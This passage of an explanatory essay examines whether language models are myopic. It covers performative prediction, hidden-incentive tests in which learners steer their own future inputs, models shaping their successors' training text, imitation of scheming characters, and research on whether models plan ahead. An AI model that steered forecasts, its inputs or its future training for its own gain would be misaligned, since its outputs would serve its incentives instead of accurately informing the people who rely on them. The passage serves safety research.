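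g₁ also won't learn to pass hints to g₂. Suppose the input is 10, the first target is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89, but g₂ is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers. g₁ could hide the ninth number, 34, in the decimals by answering 55.0000000000034, and g₂ could then add 34 to 55 to get 89. But g₂ receives the true 55 instead of g₁'s answer, so it never gets the hint, and the extra decimals only make g₁'s answer less accurate.

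The shared part f, by contrast, has to serve both predictions. If its capacity is limited, training may give up some accuracy on z₁ for a larger gain on z₂. So f is not value-myopic, but it is still consequence-blind, because the model's guess at z₁ doesn't affect later inputs or targets.

The commenter then considers giving g₂ the model's own guess at z₁. This wouldn't change how g₁ is trained, because its updates ignore the error on z₂. But training could push f to steer g₁ toward answers that help g₂, unless the designers blocked that path. A transformer is more like f than g₁, because it uses the same weights at every position and the error on every prediction adjusts them. Its consequence-blindness therefore depends on the text being fixed or, if it isn't, on how training handles the link from the model's outputs to its later inputs.

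### When predictions change what they predict

Outside pretraining, forecasts often influence the events they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a performative prediction can also make itself wrong. For example, a traffic forecast may send drivers away from the road where it predicted a jam.

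Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that there are two different standards for a good forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. In one version, with numbers chosen for illustration, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%. If the forecaster learns from the results and now says 74%, the chance rises to 74.8%. With further updates, the forecast and the chance both approach 75%, where they agree. They call a forecast that matches the chance it produces performatively stable.

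But a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error than the accurate forecast of 75% (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though the chance of heads is then only 77%. Exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible error once its own influence is taken into account. This is steering in the sense that matters here, because the forecast reduces error by changing the world rather than by describing it more accurately.

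A learner ends up with one or the other depending on how training computes its updates. Oesterheld and colleagues examine a model that makes a forecast, observes an outcome the forecast may have influenced, and then adjusts by ordinary gradient steps. Each step is based on how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the outcome that occurred, and doesn't account for the possibility that a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Under suitable conditions, such training leads to forecasts that match their own results, like the 75% in the coin example.

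Even the last row of the earlier table therefore doesn't guarantee steering. Suppose a program drew first words from the model's own probabilities and trained the model on them with ordinary gradient steps. Each draw would make the drawn word more likely, whether it was A or B. These changes would cancel out on average, so the model would have no systematic tendency towards B. A policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, instead raises the probability of outputs that led to good scores. If the score included the loss on both words, this method would push the model towards B. One commenter on the myopia post argued on similar grounds that OpenAI's o1, which learned from rewards for its written reasoning, is no longer consequence-blind.

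A self-consistent forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI whose forecast of a bank run affects how many readers withdraw their money. With their numbers, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. If the forecast is repeatedly adjusted in small steps towards the observed outcomes, it settles at 10% when it starts below 60% and at 90% when it starts above 60%. The model might thus help to cause a bank run without any pressure from training to cause one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that accurate predictions can also be uninformative, by constructing predictions that match the outcome probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

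### Training on text that models wrote

LLMs now write a good deal of the text that later LLMs train on. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that this partly breaks the assumptions behind consequence-blindness, though the practical effect is unclear.

Much of the original argument still holds. Suppose one model's articles end up in the training text of its successor. The articles are fixed by the time the successor trains, and favouring B still raises the successor's loss overall. The first model influenced the new training text, but it isn't rewarded for making that text easier to predict, because its own training is over.

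The main concern in the post is models that predict text related to their own behaviour. Ordinarily, a model can treat the writer of a text as somebody else. If the writer is a near copy of the model, the model's own inclinations are evidence about the next token, and many different habits might be self-confirming. The post says it is not at all clear what such a model should output. Another commenter worries that, although large training runs are too expensive to repeat often, cheap methods for adjusting a finished model could greatly shorten the time it takes for its outputs to affect its next training text.

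### A test for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents the HI-ADS tests, which check which learning methods reward steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that the learner causes. In each test, a learner can do better later by changing its situation now, and it passes if it does not do so.

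In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, however, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
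| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learning program to count only the current reward, so it should defect if it works as intended.

Learners trained only with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations. Each learner's updates still depended only on its current results, but learners that happened to cooperate got better results later, so they were more likely to be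 copied.

A learner can fail without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action, again counting only the current reward. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so its value estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its estimate for defecting from rounds after it had defected. This made cooperation look better than it was in any single round.

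Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Population-based training improved the recommendation system's accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had made, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

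The learners were very small, and none was a language model. Still, the results show that whether training rewards steering depends on both the loss and how developers select among models.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system in which the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions must not reward the predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. Developers could choose the version with the lowest error on a fixed set of data, but not the one whose forecasts turned out best after release. Effects discovered later can be included as ordinary observations in the data for a new training run.

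A formal version of the requirement, called consequence-invariance, uses relabelling. Suppose that, before training, a predictor assigns equal probability to two possible futures, and someone swaps their labels everywhere without altering the past. The loss should then treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. A loss that favoured a predictor for bringing about one of those futures would fail this test.

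The system could still learn to make action-conditional predictions, such as what would happen if it released a particular forecast. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, it could forecast a change without gaining anything from causing it. A consequence-blind objective therefore rules out rewarding the system for the consequences of its forecasts, but it doesn't stop the system from becoming good at predicting them.

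### What the objective leaves open

Even if the training objective took no account of consequences, that would not settle what the trained network does. Scott Alexander supports this point in Astral Codex Ten by comparing training with evolution. Selection for reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

Alexander admits that the comparison mixes two levels. Evolution corresponds more closely to AI companies, which design models for profit, while next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's way of learning by predicting its next sensations. Even in the corrected comparison, what a learning process rewards differs from what the learner ends up doing. Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as how far along the line it is as positions on spiral curves in six dimensions,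 and compares them by rotating the curves. The loss rewarded only good predictions of line breaks, and training produced this method of making them.

So a pretrained model could take consequences into account even though pretraining never rewarded it for them, most likely through imitation. Much of the training text comes from people who were trying to achieve something, and a model that is good at predicting a scheming character will write scheming lines. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that the resulting actions would seek power for the simulated character and not for the model. Bengio and colleagues still consider imitation a serious risk. They think learning to predict human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, and they would not build their predictor from a pretrained LLM.

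A second possibility is that a model predicts human text honestly but steers text it has written itself. If the training text contains nothing like the model's own output, the loss neither rewards nor penalises this steering. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it. But the steering would need some other source, such as imitation or an accident of how training generalises. The myopia post reports that larger models often detect that they are generating text, because their output drifts away from what people write. Several commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

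One way to find out is to test a finished model. In 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed giving pretrained LLMs the prisoner's dilemma, but reported no results. The test was meant for learning methods, and a finished LLM needs some way to learn what it is supposed to maximise. If a prompt explained the goal, the result would depend on the prompt's wording. The post's preferred method is to train the model further on the game, rewarding it only for the current round. According to the post, if the model kept cooperating, that would be fairly strong evidence that it was malign.

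A cooperative answer could also be imitation, since the training text has many examples of people cooperating. One commenter thought this was a central obstacle to testing LLMs this way. The reply was to make the test different enough from the training text that imitation would no longer help, for instance by writing it in an invented language.

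## Do models look ahead while they predict the next token?

Pretraining can reward a model for working out what comes later in a text, but only experiments can show whether trained models do this. Look-ahead means that a model contains information about text beyond the next token. The evidence for it has changed a good deal since 2023.

### A search that found nothing

In 2023 a blogger tried to find one clear case of GPT-3 or GPT-4 looking ahead, using tasks in which a writer needs to know the end before starting. The blogger found that the second word of a rhyming pair usually fitted worse than the first, as one would expect if the models never chose the two together. For example, GPT-3 rhymed "shell" with "tell" in a poem about an angry turtle. "Shell" suits a turtle, but "tell" seems to be there only for the rhyme.

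GPT-4 also failed an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine three functions, f (square), g (add 2) and h (multiply by 3), to turn 4 into 50. The answer is g(h(f(4))), because squaring gives 16, tripling gives 48 and adding 2 gives 50. The function applied last is written first, so a writer has to work out the whole calculation before writing anything. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), although it correctly gave the value of that expression as 196 when asked. GPT-4 had similar trouble unscrambling sentences. The words "broke he saw the" can make "he broke the saw", but GPT-4 tended to use "saw" as a verb, which leaves no good place for "broke".

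The blogger concluded that models could write surprisingly sophisticated text without anticipating anything, but acknowledged that they might look ahead on other tasks. GPT-4 could solve the function puzzle if it first tried several combinations in writing. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these failures are now mainly of historical interest.

The blogger explained that success would not have proved much either. In poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often contains words that lead up to "you", such as "with". A model that has learned this pattern could reach "you" one word at a time, without representing "you" until the end. The finished poem would look the same as a planned one, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

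### Rhymes that come before their lines

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller assistants. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to represent the model's internal activity using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. The researchers could trace which features had contributed to a word, and turn a feature up or down to see what changed.

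The researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token after the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

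To test whether these features mattered, the researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word, but the same intervention on any other token had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line. Instead of using "like" to set up a comparison with a rabbit, Claude wrote words that led to "habit".

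In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In a poem about rain, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan its rhymes. Still, a word planned several tokens ahead shaped the words leading up to it, which would not happen if the model reached its rhymes without planning them.

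### Which other models do this?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that many earlier reports of planning relied on too weak a test. Researchers had often trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and treated its success at predicting later words as evidence of a plan. But a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model doesn't need to plan.

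Hanna and Ameisen require two kinds of causal effect:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". But it would probably write "is" next even if it didn't know the capital, so representing "Austin" early would not be backward planning.

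One study tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. Pretraining directly rewards this small amount of look-ahead because it improves the next prediction. Of the five Qwen-3 models studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always predicted "a".

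In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more probable, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right, perhaps because models choose "a" by default. Ignorance of the coming word does not fully explain the smaller models' failures, since in a similar test with counting problems, some could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

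Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning. But when they steered the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, they saw forward and backward planning. Both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that models can have information without using it. They could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and more clearly in larger ones, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on that information.

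Base models matter most for judging pretraining. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) was an early attempt to repeat Anthropic's experiment on two of them. One prompt was a four-line poem missing its last word, which should rhyme with "about". Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when applied at the last token of the prompt. Jacopin first presented this as a replication, then added a correction. Steering had changed Claude's rhyme when applied at the newline, several words earlier. Steering at the last token only affects the choice of the next word, so the Gemma result is compatible with improvisation.

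*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up covering four small base models, mainly targeted the newline. When Jacopin steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line, the injected word became the line's first word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin also replaced all of the newline's internal activity with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

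Jacopin interprets this result as a limit on where the earlier finding applies, rather than a refutation of it. The models are, by Jacopin's estimate, a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they rhymed only when the prompt contained another rhyming couplet. The search for features was also more likely to find ones that promote particular output words, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing all of the activity at the newline avoids this problem.

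So far, look-ahead has had more influence in larger models. All the models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, so today's models probably look ahead more than these results suggest. It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from pretraining alone, because the clearest cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the largest Qwen-3 model, were also trained further after pretraining.

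### Preparation or by-product?

A model can hold information about later tokens even if it didn't compute that information for their sake. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something that doesn't help the current prediction because it will help later ones. With **breadcrumbs**, the model computes what helps the current prediction, and this also happens to help later ones.

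To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the ordinary training signal is the sum of these terms:

∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, for every i ≤ j

Myopic training removes the terms in which i is smaller than j, which reward computation for its usefulness at later positions. Later positions can still use what earlier positions computed. The increase in loss from removing these terms, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helped.

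Wu and colleagues first built a task that is very hard to do well without pre-caching. At each step, the model receives a random number and must return either that number or a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A model can easily compute and store one sine per step, but would struggle to compute all ten at once. Ordinary models had losses of at most 0.10, while myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, which is the loss from always answering zero. The ordinary models learned to store the sines even when only 1% of steps required the sum, so most of the stored sines would never be used.

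Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Information from earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that benefit (all but 0.12). In another test, a new model could read the ordinary model's stored computations and use all its own capacity for the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current token by computing information for later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most look-ahead in a model of this size.

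They then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million upwards, the myopia gap grew with model size, the same trend as in the informal experiments at Conjecture. But Wu and colleagues started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, and myopic training from scratch might have produced a different gap. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation over longer stretches.

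### Tracing a feature to its training signal

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs leave out another way in which a model can learn something it doesn't yet need. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, take a feature at one position in a text and split the training signal into three parts:

total signal = direct + pre-cached + shared

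The direct and pre-cached parts both pass through the network's activity at the current position. The direct part comes from the error on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from errors on later tokens. The shared part doesn't pass through that activity. It exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at the fiftieth token may also appear at the tenth, where it isn't useful.

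Rofin and colleagues applied this to Othello, a board game in which the positions of the discs determine which moves are legal. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games. It never saw a board, but probes could recover the board from its internal activity. Some squares matter for the next prediction because flipping the disc there would change which moves are legal. Others don't matter yet. To see why the network learned both kinds, they trained it a second time in exactly the same way and measured how much each signal had pushed it towards representing the squares. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means that the signal helped:

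| Signal | Squares that matter for the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal clearly helped only with squares that mattered immediately. The network learned the others too, mainly through shared weights and to a lesser extent through pre-caching, but represented them less well. This explains why earlier researchers could recover a board from such networks but found it unreliable. It also means a feature with no present use is not necessarily preparation for the future.

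Blocking pre-caching had a larger effect in small models trained on children's stories than in GPT-2. Normally trained models reached a loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for myopic ones. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well, but representing how far the story had progressed depended partly on pre-caching. The gap in loss is surprisingly large, since Wu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.12 in a bigger model. Part of the reason may be that Rofin and colleagues also stopped errors on later tokens from training the weights that package earlier information for retrieval, while Wu and colleagues allowed this.

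Retraining a large model just to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They removed one feature at a single token and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = change in all later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests pre-caching. Features related to code and formal structure were especially likely to have a very high or very low Q. Rofin and colleagues then trained a separate linear map to predict tokens up to five places further on from the model's current activity, and checked which features the map relied on. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the map should have relied most on features with a high Q. Instead, Q correlated negatively with how much the map relied on a feature at every distance, so the map tended to rely most on features the model was using for its next prediction. Rofin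 and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This is good evidence about typical look-ahead over a few tokens in a fairly small model. It is weaker evidence about rare cases such as rhymes, where a plan may involve only a few features out of thousands. Breadcrumbs are also compatible with some kinds of planning. In the sentence about the accountant, the feature for the coming noun also helps the model choose the current token, "an". The direct signal could produce this feature without any pre-caching, yet the feature takes part in backward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

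### Finding a path

A graph can have a single correct route to the end, unlike a poem or ordinary prose. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks and compressed the models' internal activity into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between a model's activity before it started answering and its activity at each later token, that is, how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

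The answer depended on the task. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, the measure had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the measure didn't fall steadily. On short paths, with two nodes between the start and the goal, the earlier activity revealed more about the second of these nodes than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to how a person might work backwards from the goal.

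Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. In cases where a model gave a correct path, they checked what its earlier activity revealed about the correct path it had not used:

| Model trained on next tokens | Correct answers | Information about unused correct path, relative to decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths (4 nodes) | 92% | 7.60 times |
| Long paths (6 nodes) | 60% | 1.45 times |

The models therefore kept some information about an alternative path, at least on short paths. This doesn't show that they compared the two paths. Either correct path could be the continuation of the text, so representing both could also help a model that only predicts the text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution against reading mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

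Next-token training can also fail to produce look-ahead when a task requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, gives the best-known example. It uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and specifies the centre and the tip of one arm. The model must list the nodes from the centre to that tip.

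To choose the right arm, a model has to trace the path back from the tip or follow every arm outwards. The models learn the Clever Hans cheat instead, so they can follow an arm only after the text has revealed its first node. When they have to produce that node themselves, they do no better than chance, which with five arms means they are right about a fifth of the time.

More training doesn't easily fix this, because only one token per example can still be used to teach the model to trace an arm. Tracing an arm takes several steps, and learning some of them doesn't help until the model has learned them all. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers to run from the tip to the centre, the same networks solved the task. They had the capacity to find the path, but the usual order of the answer allowed a shortcut that prevented them from learning to find it.

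Next-token training gave 92% accuracy on the short paths in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' graphs, which looks like a counterexample to the earlier finding, but only 60% on the long paths, which fits that finding better. The 60% is below chance if the decoy also starts at the start node, because a model choosing an exit at random would then be right about two times in three. A model trained to predict several tokens at once reached 85% on the long paths.

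### Expecting an ending and choosing one

Here is how far each finding goes towards meeting the four conditions for foresight:

| Finding | Predicts | Prediction alters present output | Prediction differs by possible action | Action chosen because of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later tokens readable in Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| "An" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
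| "Rabbit" before its line in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Unused correct path in small transformers | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| First step on the star graph | No | No | No | No |

In the rhyme study, the most striking of these, a representation of the last word affects the words that lead up to it, since changing the representation changes those words. That is anticipation in the broad sense, and it refutes the idea that a next-token predictor can only improvise. The claim that Claude considered "rabbit" and "habit" and picked the one that made a better line goes further, though it is a natural one to make.

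But a purely passive predictor could behave in the same way. Human poets often have a rhyme in mind when they begin a line. To predict a poet's next word, it helps to guess the ending that the poet has in mind and work out which words would lead to it:

P(next word) = sum over endings of P(ending) × P(next word | ending)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "rabbit" a 60% chance of ending the line and "habit" 40%, and that "like" comes next in 30% of lines ending in "rabbit" and 5% of those ending in "habit". The model should then give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. If someone suppresses "rabbit" completely, the probability falls to 5%, and the model starts writing towards "habit". The Anthropic researchers found this pattern, which doesn't require the model to compare how good the two endings would be. Both words could be active simply because the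 model gives each some probability of being the one the poet has in mind.

Selection would run in the other direction. The model would predict which ending each possible next word would lead to, and favour the word with the better result. The interventions on Claude changed which ending was active, but not how good an ending would be or which ending a particular word would lead to, so we can't use them to distinguish selection from expectation.

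This difference is arguably less clear when a model writes its own text. If expecting "rabbit" makes Claude write towards "rabbit", the expectation functions like an intention, since it guides a whole sequence of words towards one result, as a person's plan would. But we still don't know why that ending became active. If it was only the most likely ending, Claude was acting on a forecast. It would have foresight in the demanding sense only if it favoured the ending, or the words leading to it, because the result compared well with the alternatives.

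An experiment could separate these explanations by training a model on text in which good results are no more common than bad ones. Suppose the text were couplets by a poet who begins each second line without thinking about the rhyme and often fails to find one. Some openings would make a rhyme easier to reach than others, but the poet would use both kinds equally often. A passive predictor would copy those frequencies, while a model that compared results would avoid the harder openings and so rhyme more often than the poet.

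Researchers could then look inside the model before it wrote the opening. If they found separate predictions of where two openings would lead, they could change one prediction from a good rhyme to a bad one. The probability of that opening should then fall if the model selects openings by where they lead, but stay the same if it only predicts the careless poet, who never took the rhyme into account.

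A network trained from scratch on random Othello games would be a better test subject than an existing language model, which has read many careful poets and might imitate them. Players in those games are equally likely to choose any legal move, so the best possible predictor gives every legal move the same probability, however well it represents the board. If such a network consistently favoured moves that led to a win, it could not have learned to do so by imitating the players.

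## Is predicting what follows someone else's action the same as predicting what follows one's own?

When a player picks Othello moves at random, each move changes the board but reveals nothing about what the player knew. Most actions that people write about are evidence of what the person knew, because people act for reasons and often know things that the text leaves out. Anyone who reads that a neighbour took an umbrella can guess that the forecast was bad. A model trained on such records learns to draw these inferences. They go wrong when the model itself starts to act, because its own actions don't provide the same evidence.

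Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### A prize, a frog and an expert

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trains on many records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

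Call the box that holds the prize Θ, the box that someone opens A, and what they find O. Θ affects A, because the expert knows where the prize is, and it also affects O. That makes Θ a hidden common cause, or confounder, of the action and the outcome. When the model watches the expert open box 1, the calculation runs like this:

1. Before anyone acts, P(Θ = 1) = 1/2.
2. The expert opens box 1 if the prize is there and never otherwise, so P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) = 1 and P(A = 1 | Θ = 2) = 0.
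3. The expert therefore opens box 1 half the time: P(A = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.
4. By Bayes' rule, P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1.
5. The prize is certain: P(prize | A = 1) = 1.

This is all correct, and a good predictor has to learn it. A model that doesn't represent Θ would learn the last line anyway, since every record ends with a prize.

Now suppose the model chooses the box. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, as in step 3, and a program draws box 1. If the model then continues with steps 4 and 5, it predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if the program had drawn box 2. But the draw was equivalent to a coin toss, so it gives no evidence of where the prize is.

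The mistake is in step 2, which describes someone who knows Θ. The model opens box 1 with some probability q that is the same wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × 1/2) ÷ (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The first calculation conditions on the action, treating it as something observed. The second treats it as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion, and they point out that it doesn't depend on a perfect expert. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time. Step 4 becomes (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9:

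| | Expert always right | Expert right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| P(prize \| A = 1), after watching the expert | 1 | 0.9 |
| P(prize \| do(A = 1)), after a blind choice | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More records of the same kind would only make the model surer of 0.9.

This complicates the third condition for foresight, that a system's predictions differ according to which of its possible actions it takes. A passive predictor can produce a number for each box that looks like an action-conditional prediction, but each number is a prediction of what happens when the expert opens that box. In this example, the numbers are also useless for choosing a box, because the predictor expects a prize whichever one is opened.

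Which calculation is right can't be determined from the records alone. If a host waited to see which box someone opened and then slipped the prize into it, the records would look the same, but opening box 1 would now cause the prize to be there. Ortega and colleagues make this point by reversing the causal arrow between A and Θ, and conclude that one has to know the causal structure to work out the effect of an intervention. A model writing fiction is in the host's position, because if it writes that the prize was in the left-hand box, then in that story it was. The model can therefore correctly treat its own sentence as settled fact in a story, but not when it is answering a question about the world.

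### A guess that turns into evidence

A language model processes a token it generated exactly as it would if someone else had written it. Chat formats mark which turns are the assistant's, but the markers don't show whether the speaker knew or was guessing.

Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. Let θ stand for whatever a human writer would have known. If a person had written all three words, the evidence about θ would combine like this, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

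P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

If the model wrote x₂, one factor has to go:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The missing factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), is the evidence about θ that x₂ would have provided if someone informed had written it. The word x₂ still matters in the last factor, because the user's next word may be a reaction to it. Ortega and colleagues say that one cannot learn from one's own actions, only from their effects.

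Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Its input now includes the statement that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such statements in the training text mostly knew who the author was, so the model may go on to generate text defending the guess.

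Ortega and colleagues open with an invented conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI answers cheeseburgers. The customer says it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When asked again, the AI answers cheeseburgers, and the same exchange repeats. Only the customer has provided evidence about the menu, but the AI also treats its own claim as evidence because it is part of the input.

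The brain seems to get around this problem with a signal that a plain sequence model lacks. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then tell the effects of the body's own movements from events outside. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

The error can get worse over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator of an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best. If it tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any particular other machine, should fall to a third of what they were (0.25 ÷ 0.75). But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert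 had made it, that choice multiplies the odds by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1), so they end up doubled despite the loss.

In one of three simulated runs of this kind, the imitator played machine 3, a bad one, in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another it mostly played a different bad machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the imitator treated its past choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was playing the best one by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the first method gets stuck.

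*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar problem that engineers have met in self-driving cars. If a system learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, it may learn to brake whenever the brake light is on. In the recordings, the human driver kept braking because of some hazard, and the light was on because the driver was braking. When the system drives, its own braking turns on the light, and the light then causes it to keep braking.

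### When the problem disappears

If the records and the prompt both state where the prize is, the expert's choice adds no information, so conditioning on that choice and intervening on it give the same answer. The difference is also small when the context reveals most of what an expert would have known. A sum, for example, contains everything needed to solve it, so a model's predictions improve less from treating its own earlier steps as testimony. A question about an obscure person's birthday is more like the two boxes, because an expert may know the answer when the context doesn't reveal it.

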